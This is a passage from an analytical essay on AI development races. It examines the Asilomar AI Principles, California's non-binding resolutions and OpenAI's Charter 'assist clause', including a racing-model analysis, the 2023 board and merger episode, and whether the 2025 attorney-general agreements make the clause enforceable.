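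This vagueness was one reason Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Institute's previous conference in 2015, refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably, and that such trust had often been misplaced in the past. He wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. He also wanted governments to look for undeclared systems, which would be detectable from their heavy use of processors, network capacity and electricity.

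Hibbard's proposal would have helped teams check on one another, though he was not writing about Principle 5 specifically. He expected companies to object that openness would take away their competitive advantage, and he answered that the stakes for humanity were too high for this to matter. The stakes are high, but that does not solve the problem, because each company would still prefer its rivals to open up first.

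### Arms races and shared profits

Principle 18 is confusingly headed "AI Arms Race" but is about weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These weapons can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. The main competitors are states, and the danger does not depend on anyone cutting corners, because a weapon that worked exactly as its owner intended could still provoke a neighbour into building more. The danger does not depend on advanced AI either. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, told the Institute he was worried about the "stupid AI" that armies would field first, which would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians.

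States can also ban a type of weapon by treaty, so Principle 18 had a clearer next step than Principle 5. In July 2018 the Institute organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and asked both companies and individuals to join. Fortune (2018) reported that 26 countries had endorsed a ban. But the United Nations forum on the issue works by consensus, and a handful of countries blocked progress that summer. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

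Principle 18 does not cover competition between companies. Hibbard supported it but complained that it left out economic and political arms races, which he thought would also have consequences most people would not want.

Two other principles bear on racing because they concern what happens after someone wins. Under Principle 15, the prosperity that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23 calls for superintelligence to serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". If competitors believed that the winner would act this way, there would be less enmity between them. Principle 23 relates more closely than Principle 15 to the OpenAI founders' fear of a dictatorship.

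Bengio told the Institute that one of the greatest dangers was people handling AI irresponsibly or maliciously for personal gain, and he thought a more equal world would reduce that danger. But Principle 15's call for sharing does not specify who should pay, how much, or to whom. Hibbard pointed out that it could be compatible with both subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems. The Windfall Clause later proposed a schedule of payments to fill this gap.

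### What researchers thought of Principle 5

None of the researchers Conn interviewed about Principle 5 in August 2017 opposed it, but they disagreed about the obstacles to it. The philosopher Susan Schneider blamed countries and corporations with "a stake in secrecy". Craw, who had doubted that anyone could police the principle, thought success would depend on "who's in this space with you". Lin, who thought a cooperative culture had to come first, would have merged Principle 5 into the principle on research culture.

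The psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners on safety "really just an act of selfishness". This is true of a company that risks a disaster to make its owners rich, but it fits OpenAI's founders less well. Someone who sincerely believes, as Musk did, that a rival's victory would be bad for the world may cut corners out of public spirit. Appeals to the common good will not stop them, because they already think winning serves it.

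John Havens, an executive director at IEEE, questioned whether companies had to choose between safety and success. He argued that a company that cuts corners is "also cutting innovation", because time spent on safety standards helps a company find ways to build trust and offer a better product. If he was right, the trade-off in the racing model is too pessimistic, and companies have a commercial reason to follow Principle 5. His argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a system that mishandles their data. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers cannot see that a company has made one less likely and so have little reason to pay extra for the added safety.

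### California and Beijing

In June 2018 the California Assembly passed ACR 215, a resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The Senate passed it on 30 August by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute announced that California had "unanimously adopted legislation".

This was misleading, because ACR 215 is not a law. *Does a Legislative Resolution Prevail Over a Statute?* (Micheli, 2022) explains that California's constitution allows the Legislature to make law only by statute, whereas a resolution expresses the Legislature's opinion. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* adds that resolutions do not go to the governor and have no legal force. ACR 215 therefore placed no new duty on AI developers, and nobody could sue a company for ignoring Principle 5.

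Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who led the effort, said that endorsing the principles would help "to reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI while spreading its benefits widely. This suggests that legislators did not intend to slow anyone down, though his reason may be compatible with Principle 5, since a state can want its companies to be both successful and careful.

A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, stalled in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) judged the principles as relevant as they had been in 2017 but noted that they were not legally binding. The Assembly approved the resolution 74 to 0, but CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows no progress after it went to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that, on the same day, the state filed a resolution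 the Legislature had adopted supporting a different set of principles, the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

No organisation had registered support or opposition when the Assembly committee considered ACR 96. Large AI companies had plenty at stake in Californian politics by then and would have been unlikely to stay silent about a measure they expected to delay their products.

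In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, together with leading universities and a group of companies, issued the Beijing AI Principles, one of which calls for cooperation across organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". This shows that Chinese institutions were willing to endorse a goal similar to Asilomar's, only two years after the Asilomar participants had noticed their lack of Chinese contacts, though the drafters did not necessarily borrow from Asilomar. The Beijing wording is broader in one respect, because it treats the race itself as something to avoid and not just the corner-cutting. It is no easier to enforce, and it does not specify which races count as malicious.

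### Do principles change conduct?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, published in 2018 by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, reports an experiment on whether a written code affects the decisions of people who build software. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, and gave a control group no such instruction, but the code had no observable effect on the answers.

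This result is evidence against the idea that reading a list of principles improves a developer's judgement, but it is weaker evidence about Principle 5. The experiment tested individuals on hypothetical cases after a single reminder, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. It also did not involve rivals, so it could not test whether a principle might reduce racing by reassuring each team about the others, even if nobody's private views changed.

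Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made a broader argument in his 2019 paper *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements about AI, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance gave them undeserved credibility, because medicine has several things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping their patients and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. They can also draw on a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into everyday decisions. If they fail badly, they can lose their licence or be sued.

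An AI researcher in 2017 had few of these supports. A researcher who thought a launch was premature had obligations to an employer that might want to go ahead, and no professional body could bar a colleague from the field for skipping a test. Mittelstadt's comparison suggests that signing the Asilomar list was easier than acting on it, and that agreement on such general wording can hide serious disagreement about what to do. It does not prove that principles are useless, since medicine also had to build its institutions over time.

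Blue and Hogan (2024) argued in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Asilomar process strengthened industry's control over AI governance because the people who develop the technology set the terms of the debate, leaving the public and regulators to react. The objection has some force for Principle 5, which relies on competitors to restrain one another. It applies less well to the later work of the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, said in February 2026 that public safety must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act.

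Defenders of shared principles can reply that such principles can lead to rules. The best precedent comes from an earlier meeting at Asilomar. As Blue and Hogan recount, in 1974 a group of scientists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers voluntarily stopped. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to agree on conditions for resuming the work, including physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms inside the laboratory. Little more than a year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned these containment principles into guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its funding.

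The AI principles have had no comparable success. California passed a statute in 2025 that binds developers of the most powerful models, but that was seven years after ACR 215, so it is hard to give the resolution much of the credit. The biologists also had advantages that the AI researchers lacked. They had already stopped the experiments, and their recommendations described precautions that a laboratory could check. When veterans of the 1975 meeting reconvened with others 25 years later, the participants concluded that the original approach no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because powerful commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests were strong in AI from the start. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from a careless biologist, but in 2017 Google funded DeepMind and donors funded OpenAI.

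## What did OpenAI promise to do if another project neared AGI first?

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a project that neared AGI first and start helping it, if the project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. This assist clause was the only one of the four commitments in which a developer promised to leave the race. But OpenAI kept the power to judge whether a rival qualified and left the terms of its help to later negotiation.

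### How the Charter was written

The Charter names no authors. OpenAI describes it as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman recalling in 2018 that "when we wrote our charter" they discussed what they would refuse to do however much money it made. He said they published the result "so the public would hold us accountable to that".

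Amodei, the OpenAI researcher who had joined the Partnership's board in 2017, appears to have pushed for the assist clause. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, his notes show that he argued for a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would give its resources to a rival that came closer to building AGI safely. The notes may exaggerate his role, since they are his own account and he later co-founded a competitor. A merger would at least have forced the two sides to settle who controlled the combined project, but the published clause does not mention one.

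When OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, it had reason to think another project might reach AGI first. According to a timeline that OpenAI later published, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was heading for certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, and he resigned as co-chair the next month. A developer gives up little by promising to help the winner when its own chances look poor, but that is also when it is most willing to make such a promise.

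The founders may have been sincere about this promise. In a 2019 interview quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, Brockman said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

### What each phrase leaves open

OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It introduced this promise by saying that it feared "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise does not restrain OpenAI before that late stage.

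The Charter does not define "value-aligned". It presumably means sharing OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, but most developers claim a similar mission. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". Nearly every large rival qualifies if such statements are enough, but perhaps none does if OpenAI has to be convinced that the rival means them. Seven years after OpenAI made the promise, *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to ask whether OpenAI considered the other leading companies mission-aligned.

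"Safety-conscious" is a weak requirement if taken literally, because a laboratory can be conscious of a danger and still be unable to prevent it. It might also guard carefully against criminals misusing its system while paying little attention to whether the system itself will behave as intended. OpenAI again decides whether a rival qualifies, but to judge well it would need to see the rival's test results, which the rival has no duty to share.

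Whether a project "comes close" depends on what counts as AGI. The Charter's definition requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which could mean most occupations or most of the work people are paid for. Two laboratories could therefore agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI. Judging how close an unfinished system is to AGI would be even harder.

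The words "before we do" are ambiguous. They could mean that the rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, so the clause would no longer apply if OpenAI got close first. They could also mean that the rival is close to building AGI before OpenAI builds it, which might happen late in a race that OpenAI had led for years.

"Stop competing" must at least mean that OpenAI would no longer try to build AGI first. In 2018 it was a nonprofit funded by donations, so competing mostly meant research and hiring. For a company with products, the phrase might also mean that it would stop selling them or stop training new models to improve them. The Charter does not specify how long OpenAI would have to stop competing, or whether it could start again if the other project stalled or became careless.

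"Start assisting" could mean anything from answering technical questions to handing over the whole laboratory. *Not for Private Gain* suggests that OpenAI could offer "compute, talent, and IP" (computing power, staff and intellectual property). In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety", which sounds narrower, since a company could do that by lending a rival its safety researchers and nothing else. The rival would also have to accept the help.

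OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", presumably with the project it was helping. Postponing them loses much of the advantage of promising early, because in 2018 nobody knew who would be ahead, so OpenAI could have accepted terms that were fair to whichever side lost. Under the clause, the two sides would bargain later, when both knew exactly what each was giving up.

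The agreements could also conflict with antitrust law. Felstead examines the risk that regulators will treat cooperation on safety as an agreement to restrict output or divide a market. A deal in which one leading developer withdraws in favour of another resembles both. Until 2024, the American antitrust agencies' joint position was that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. That year, Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even from lawful cooperation.

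OpenAI wrote that a typical condition for the promise to take effect "might be" that a rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so OpenAI could choose another. The Charter does not require OpenAI to estimate a rival's chances regularly or publish the result, so the condition could be met without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

### When the rival's chance is 60%

Suppose OpenAI gives a careful and well-meaning rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 55%. These figures can total more than 100% because both projects might succeed. The rival puts its own chance at only 40%. Whether OpenAI has to stop competing depends on how one reads the clause.

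| Reading of the clause | Deciding figures | Must OpenAI stop? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate of the rival counts | 60% | Yes |
| The rival's estimate of itself counts | 40% | No |
| Both estimates of the rival must exceed 50% | 60% and 40% | No |
| An outsider averages the two estimates | 50% | No, but only just |
| The rival must be close and ahead, in OpenAI's view | 60% against 55% | Yes |
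| The rival must be close while OpenAI is not | 60% and 55% | No |
| The rival must be more likely than not to finish first | About 44% | No |

The last figure assumes that the two projects succeed or fail independently and that each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. The rival then succeeds alone 27% of the time. Both succeed 33% of the time, and the rival is first in half of those cases, so its overall chance of being first is 43.5%.

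The most natural reading is probably that OpenAI must stop when it believes a rival is close and ahead. OpenAI made the promise, so its own beliefs should decide when the promise applies, and in this example they mean that it does. But OpenAI could plausibly defend several of the other readings.

The word "success" is also ambiguous, since it could mean building AGI or building it safely. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI and thinks the system would have an 80% chance of being safe. The chance of building it safely is then 48%, which falls short of the "better-than-even" condition.

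This assumes honest estimates, but both sides would have reasons to distort theirs. OpenAI could escape its duty by lowering its estimate of the rival's chance of success from 60% to 50%, and no outsider could prove the lower figure wrong. If the rival's own estimate counted, the rival could get OpenAI to stop competing and start helping by claiming 51% instead of 40%.

Even if OpenAI applied the trigger honestly, it would sometimes give up its own attempt for a project that did not succeed in the expected time. A rival with a 51% chance of success within two years has a 49% chance of not having succeeded by then. The Charter does not specify what OpenAI should do in that case.

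### How a withdrawal could make the race safer

The racing model shows what the clause could achieve if it worked. Suppose three teams race at enmity 1, with the maximum capability µ also at 1 and all capabilities public. If their capabilities are random draws between 0 and 1, they average 3/4 for the leader, 1/2 for the runner-up and 1/4 for the last team. At enmity 1 the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead, which averages 1/4, so the chance of disaster is 3/4.

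If OpenAI is the runner-up and withdraws, and its help adds nothing to the leader's capability, the leader's only remaining rival is the last team. Its average lead doubles to 1/2, and the chance of disaster falls to 1/2. This is lower than the 2/3 chance in a race that starts with two random teams, because the team that withdrew was the leader's closest competitor.

Help that makes the leader more capable reduces the danger further, because the leader can use the extra capability for precautions. If OpenAI's staff and computers raised the leader's capability by 0.1, the chance of disaster would fall to about 0.40.

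If the last team drops out instead of the runner-up, the chance of disaster stays at 3/4, because the leader's nearest rival is still in the race. The assist clause therefore reduces the risk most when OpenAI is a close second.

Withdrawing can also benefit the runner-up. At enmity 0.5, with the three teams at their average capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 while OpenAI is in the race. OpenAI values a rival's safe success at half its own, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If OpenAI withdraws, the leader can take every precaution and OpenAI's payoff rises to 0.5. A team that feels as Brockman said he did would therefore have some reason to keep the promise even if nobody could enforce it. At enmity 1, OpenAI gets nothing from the leader's success, whether or not it withdraws.

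This argument depends on the runner-up knowing that it is behind and that its departure will make the leader more careful. A real laboratory in second place would usually think it could still win, and that chance is the main thing it would give up by keeping the promise.

### How the promise could fail

The leader may not believe that OpenAI has really stopped. In the three-team example at enmity 1, with average capabilities, the leader can raise its safety level from 1/4 to 1/2 after OpenAI withdraws. But this slows the leader enough that OpenAI could return, set its own safety just below 1/4 and win. OpenAI would gain almost 1/4 of the value of safe AGI by returning and nothing by staying out. A leader that foresees this will keep its safety at 1/4, and the chance of disaster will stay at 3/4.

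Helping the other project would be more convincing than only ceasing to compete, because help is harder to reverse. Once OpenAI's best researchers had moved to the other project and OpenAI's computers were running that project's experiments, OpenAI could not easily start competing again. But to be this convincing, OpenAI would have to hand over a large part of its staff and computers, and it could meet the wording of the clause with much less.

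Two laboratories may also each believe that they are the safer one. Suppose each thinks that its own AGI would be safe 70% of the time and the other's only 50%. Even if both had adopted the assist clause in good faith, neither would stop, because each would conclude that the other was not safety-conscious enough. In 2018 the project most likely to be ahead of OpenAI was DeepMind, a Google subsidiary. OpenAI, which was founded on distrust of Google, would have had to judge DeepMind to be value-aligned. Amodei's version, in which the rival had to come closer to building AGI *safely*, has the same difficulty.

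The clause does nothing about a third developer that keeps going. In the example, the risk falls only to 1/2, not to zero, because the last team remains in the race. If that team is close behind OpenAI, the benefit nearly disappears. With capabilities of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45, OpenAI's withdrawal raises the leader's lead from 0.25 to 0.30, and the chance of disaster falls only from 75% to 70%. The third team might also hire researchers who did not want to work for OpenAI's chosen partner. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes competitors in such a race as believing that "no participant can stop unilaterally", because each feels it must continue while anyone else does.

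Matching promises from the other developers would ease this problem, because the leader still has a rival to race against if the third team hasn't made one. Felstead quotes general commitments from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind to build AI responsibly or beneficially, but none of the quoted statements includes a promise to stand aside for a competitor, as OpenAI's assist clause does.

Solving all these problems would create one very powerful project. It would have its own staff and much of OpenAI's, and it would have lost the competitor most able to expose its mistakes or refuse to go along with it. The racing model leaves out this danger, but OpenAI's founders had considered it, and elsewhere the Charter commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

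The case-by-case agreements could help. Just before it withdrew, OpenAI would have a lot to offer, and it could ask in return for seats on the other project's board or a binding promise to share the benefits. The clause doesn't require it to ask. OpenAI's leaders later put more weight on competition as a safeguard. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". By that reasoning, the assist clause would remove a safeguard just when AGI was near.

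### Staying on the cutting edge

The Charter also commits OpenAI to technical leadership. OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. People disagree about whether this is compatible with a promise to step aside.

*Not for Private Gain* treats OpenAI's effort to build AGI and its assist clause as parts of one strategy. On this view, OpenAI sought technical leadership because the organisation that builds AGI has the most influence over how safe it is and who benefits. But the mission came first, and the assist clause identified in advance a situation in which OpenAI would give up that leadership because continuing to race would harm the mission.

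The three-team example gives this view some support. A laboratory far behind the leader has little help to offer, and its withdrawal does not change the leader's behaviour, so OpenAI's withdrawal would matter only if it were near the front. A leading laboratory can also better judge whether a rival is close to AGI, since it has been working on the same problems.

The same example supports the opposite view, that pursuing leadership undoes the promise. If OpenAI had never entered, the leader would have faced only the last team, and the chance of disaster would have been 1/2. OpenAI raises that chance to 3/4 by joining as the runner-up and lowers it back to 1/2 by withdrawing. Unless OpenAI's help is valuable, the clause at best removes the risk that OpenAI added by racing.

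A laboratory under pressure for a decade may train too few safety researchers and get used to short tests, and neither is easy to fix in two years. The model does not include this effect, because each team chooses its safety level once, near the end. In the model, a disaster can happen only when someone finishes, so a defender could argue that OpenAI does no harm by racing early if it leaves in time, and that two years' notice might be enough for the leader to add the precautions it had skipped.

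The clause is also less likely to apply if OpenAI leads the field, because a laboratory on the cutting edge will seldom see a rival come close to AGI "before we do". Such a laboratory will also have spent years raising money and hiring people on the expectation that it might win. The Next Web (2020) summarised a report by the journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI's office and found "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and how it operated in private. Her finding was about the organisation in general, so it does not show that OpenAI would have ignored the clause, but it is a reason to doubt that the Charter's wording would determine what OpenAI did.

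The two commitments are consistent in theory, since an organisation can race until a certain point and then stop. But OpenAI decides when it has reached that point, and its efforts to lead would make it less willing to conclude that it has. Its 2026 principles no longer contain the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI instead expects periods when it will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further with its own work.

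## Has OpenAI's promise been tested, and can anyone enforce it?

The assist clause has never faced a full test. The closest case was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board discussed a merger with its rival Anthropic, but the board was looking for a new chief executive, not acting on the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's mission but have much less power over the clause, because OpenAI's agreement with California clearly requires the company to publish the Charter but does not clearly require it to stop competing.

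### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that month. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit, covers some of what led to this. Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board then approached Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea did not get far.

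Sutskever gave his account of the merger talks with Anthropic under oath in October 2025. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". According to a Marketing AI Institute summary, he blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks. He also testified that other directors were a lot more supportive of a merger and that one of them, Helen Toner, had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account.

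Nobody in these accounts appears to have invoked the assist clause, and the directors do not seem to have thought Anthropic was close to reaching AGI first.

Still, the week was a partial test of the promise, and it went badly. A merger under Amodei would have put OpenAI's researchers and computers under a rival's leader. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her reply is fairly close to the Charter, in which OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree with her, but not those of November 2023.

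Later that week the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, describes a wave of support for him that included virtually all of its employees. Directors who invoked the clause would need those employees to hand their work to a competitor, which is a bigger demand than accepting a new chief executive, something the staff refused to do in 2023.

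The deposition also suggests that opponents of such a decision might accuse directors of bias. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and then about its links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, also of Anthropic. She seemed to be suggesting that Toner favoured Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner had published an article praising Anthropic while she was an OpenAI director, which he thought was close to "obviously inappropriate". Directors who know a rival's people are the easiest to accuse of bias, but they will often be the best able to judge whether the rival deserves OpenAI's help.

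### Microsoft's veto

An earlier dispute concerned the clause more directly. In 2019 Microsoft was preparing to invest in OpenAI, where Amodei still worked. Tech Brew reports that preserving the "merge and assist" clause was his top safety demand during the negotiations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of what followed. Altman agreed to the demand, but as the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

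He was speaking as the head of a competitor, and the figure looks exaggerated, since OpenAI could still have helped another project without merging with it. But a merger would have been the most convincing way for OpenAI to show that it had left the race. If the account is accurate, about a year after publishing the Charter OpenAI gave an investor a contractual right to block a merger.

It is unclear whether the veto affected the talks in 2023. The Marketing AI Institute guesses that the practical obstacles probably involved both companies' complex agreements with investors, but Sutskever did not say this in his testimony.

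### Has a rival already come close enough?

Statements by OpenAI's leaders in 2026 could be used to argue that the clause should already apply. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the campaign behind the open letter of 2025, cites an interview in which Altman predicted that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have something running internally that he considered AGI. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, went further on 3 September at a briefing on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which relays reporting by Axios, he welcomed his audience to the "AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

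If Altman is right and OpenAI has AGI at the end of December 2026, a rival 18 months behind would have it in mid-2028, less than two years after his forecast. By this argument, anyone who believes the forecast and thinks some careful rival is probably no more than 18 months behind should give that rival a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's Charter gives this condition as a typical example.

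But the forecast also gives OpenAI grounds to say the clause does not apply. The rival has to come close to AGI "before we do", and if OpenAI gets there at the end of 2026, it gets there first. On the more natural reading, the rival must be ahead of OpenAI as well as close to AGI, so the argument for applying the clause fails. A forecast about OpenAI's own progress cannot show that a rival is ahead, and Altman's makes it less likely.

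It is also unclear what counts as success in building AGI. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI did not explain at the launch how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. The launch materials included results in mathematics, puzzles and computer security but none from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. Even a high score on GDPval would not have settled the question, because its tasks are short and separate, unlike a job that someone holds for months. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If OpenAI relies on personal judgement to decide when AGI has arrived, an outsider would struggle to prove that a rival is two years away from it.

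OpenAI could also deny that its rivals are value-aligned. In its 2025 letter to California, OpenAI described its competitors, including Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, as for-profit companies with no charitable commitment to AGI that benefits everyone. It warned that a few powerful people and organisations might end up controlling the technology. If OpenAI judged the three companies by this description, none would qualify for its help. The passage does not mention Anthropic, whose chief executive OpenAI's board had tried to recruit.

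OpenAI does not seem to have answered the argument. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the company had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the promise. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm its commitment to the clause in its upcoming first annual report on its mission, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. The request was modest, since a company that took the promise seriously would presumably have at least decided who should track its rivals' progress.

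At the September briefing Brockman also said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", referring to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, not the Charter. The developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that for years the contract would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2023 version reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress, and Willison concluded that the older clause appeared to have ended that day.

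The Microsoft clause was binding, so the two companies could sue each other over it and had a reason to agree on a test that an accountant could apply. But the promise was only between them, so they could also drop it when that suited them both. The assist clause has no second party that could agree to cancel it, but that also means no one has a contractual right to demand that OpenAI keep it.

### What the attorneys general secured

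In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the commercial arm. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both officials accepted the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

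The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, binds OpenAI. A state court in San Francisco has jurisdiction over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Its fourth paragraph states that the new corporation "will publish" the Charter, and that the Charter describes the principles the corporation "will use to execute the Mission".

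A lawyer for OpenAI could read this as a duty to keep a web page online and give some explanation of its contents, while a lawyer for the state could read it as a promise to follow the principles as well. Delaware's announcement supports the second reading, since it lists "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among the commitments its attorney general secured. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also quotes an attorney in that office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

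Even on the second reading, OpenAI would have a lot of freedom, because the Charter's principles can conflict. In its letter to California, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about staying on the cutting edge to help explain why it needed to raise more money. If a rival came close to AGI, OpenAI could quote the same sentence as a reason to keep competing.

The mission has much stronger protection than the Charter under the California agreement.

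| | Mission | Charter, including the assist clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Certificates of incorporation of the nonprofit and the corporation | A web page that the agreement refers to |
| What OpenAI must do | The nonprofit's directors must advance it. The corporation's directors must consider nothing else on safety and security | Publish it and, on the broader reading, use its principles |
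| Nonprofit's written approval for the corporation to change it | Required | Not mentioned |
| Notice to California before a change | At least 21 days | Not mentioned |

The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address and does not reproduce the text. OpenAI might argue that it can therefore revise the Charter as long as it publishes the new version. California could answer that it agreed to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, which included the assist clause. It is hard to predict who would win.

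Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The deletion may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't change the mission that the California agreement protects. That mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot amend.

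The campaign Not For Private Gain, whose 2026 report was co-written by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, maintains that the restructuring preserved the assist clause. In a 2025 statement, it said that OpenAI "re-committed" to the promise by adopting the Charter. But the campaign conceded in the same statement that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there. When the campaign checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it marked the commitment on the Charter as fulfilled because the document was still online and still contained the clause. The check did not test whether OpenAI intended to help a rival.

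The claim describes the text correctly but overstates its force. The attorneys general did achieve something, because OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not mention the Charter, and the promise might have quietly lapsed. But the result is less impressive compared with the structure it replaced. From 2019 to 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put both the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

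### Who could sue

The best legal argument for enforcing the clause relies on the California agreement as well as the Charter. Under the agreement, directors of the new corporation may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. On other matters, they must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. Which rule applies matters a great deal because withdrawing from the race could cost shareholders most of the value of their shares.

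OpenAI put the assist clause in the Charter's section on long-term safety and justified it by citing the danger of a race without adequate precautions. This is good evidence that a decision to stop competing would be a safety issue. OpenAI could respond that the rule covers the testing and release of its models, and that leaving the industry is a question of corporate strategy. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

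Winning this point would still not force OpenAI to withdraw. Its directors could ignore all financial considerations and sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI. A judge would be reluctant to overrule them on a question that AI researchers disagree about.

The two attorneys general are the most plausible plaintiffs. California's attorney general can enforce the agreement and supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Either could argue that the nonprofit's directors had betrayed its purpose by letting the corporation race against a safer project. Proving this would require evidence of how close the other project was and how safe its system would be, and a company outside the lawsuit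 would hold much of that evidence.

The rival would probably have no case, because it has no contract with OpenAI and the terms of the California agreement apply only to the state and OpenAI. Members of the public and OpenAI's employees have the same problem.

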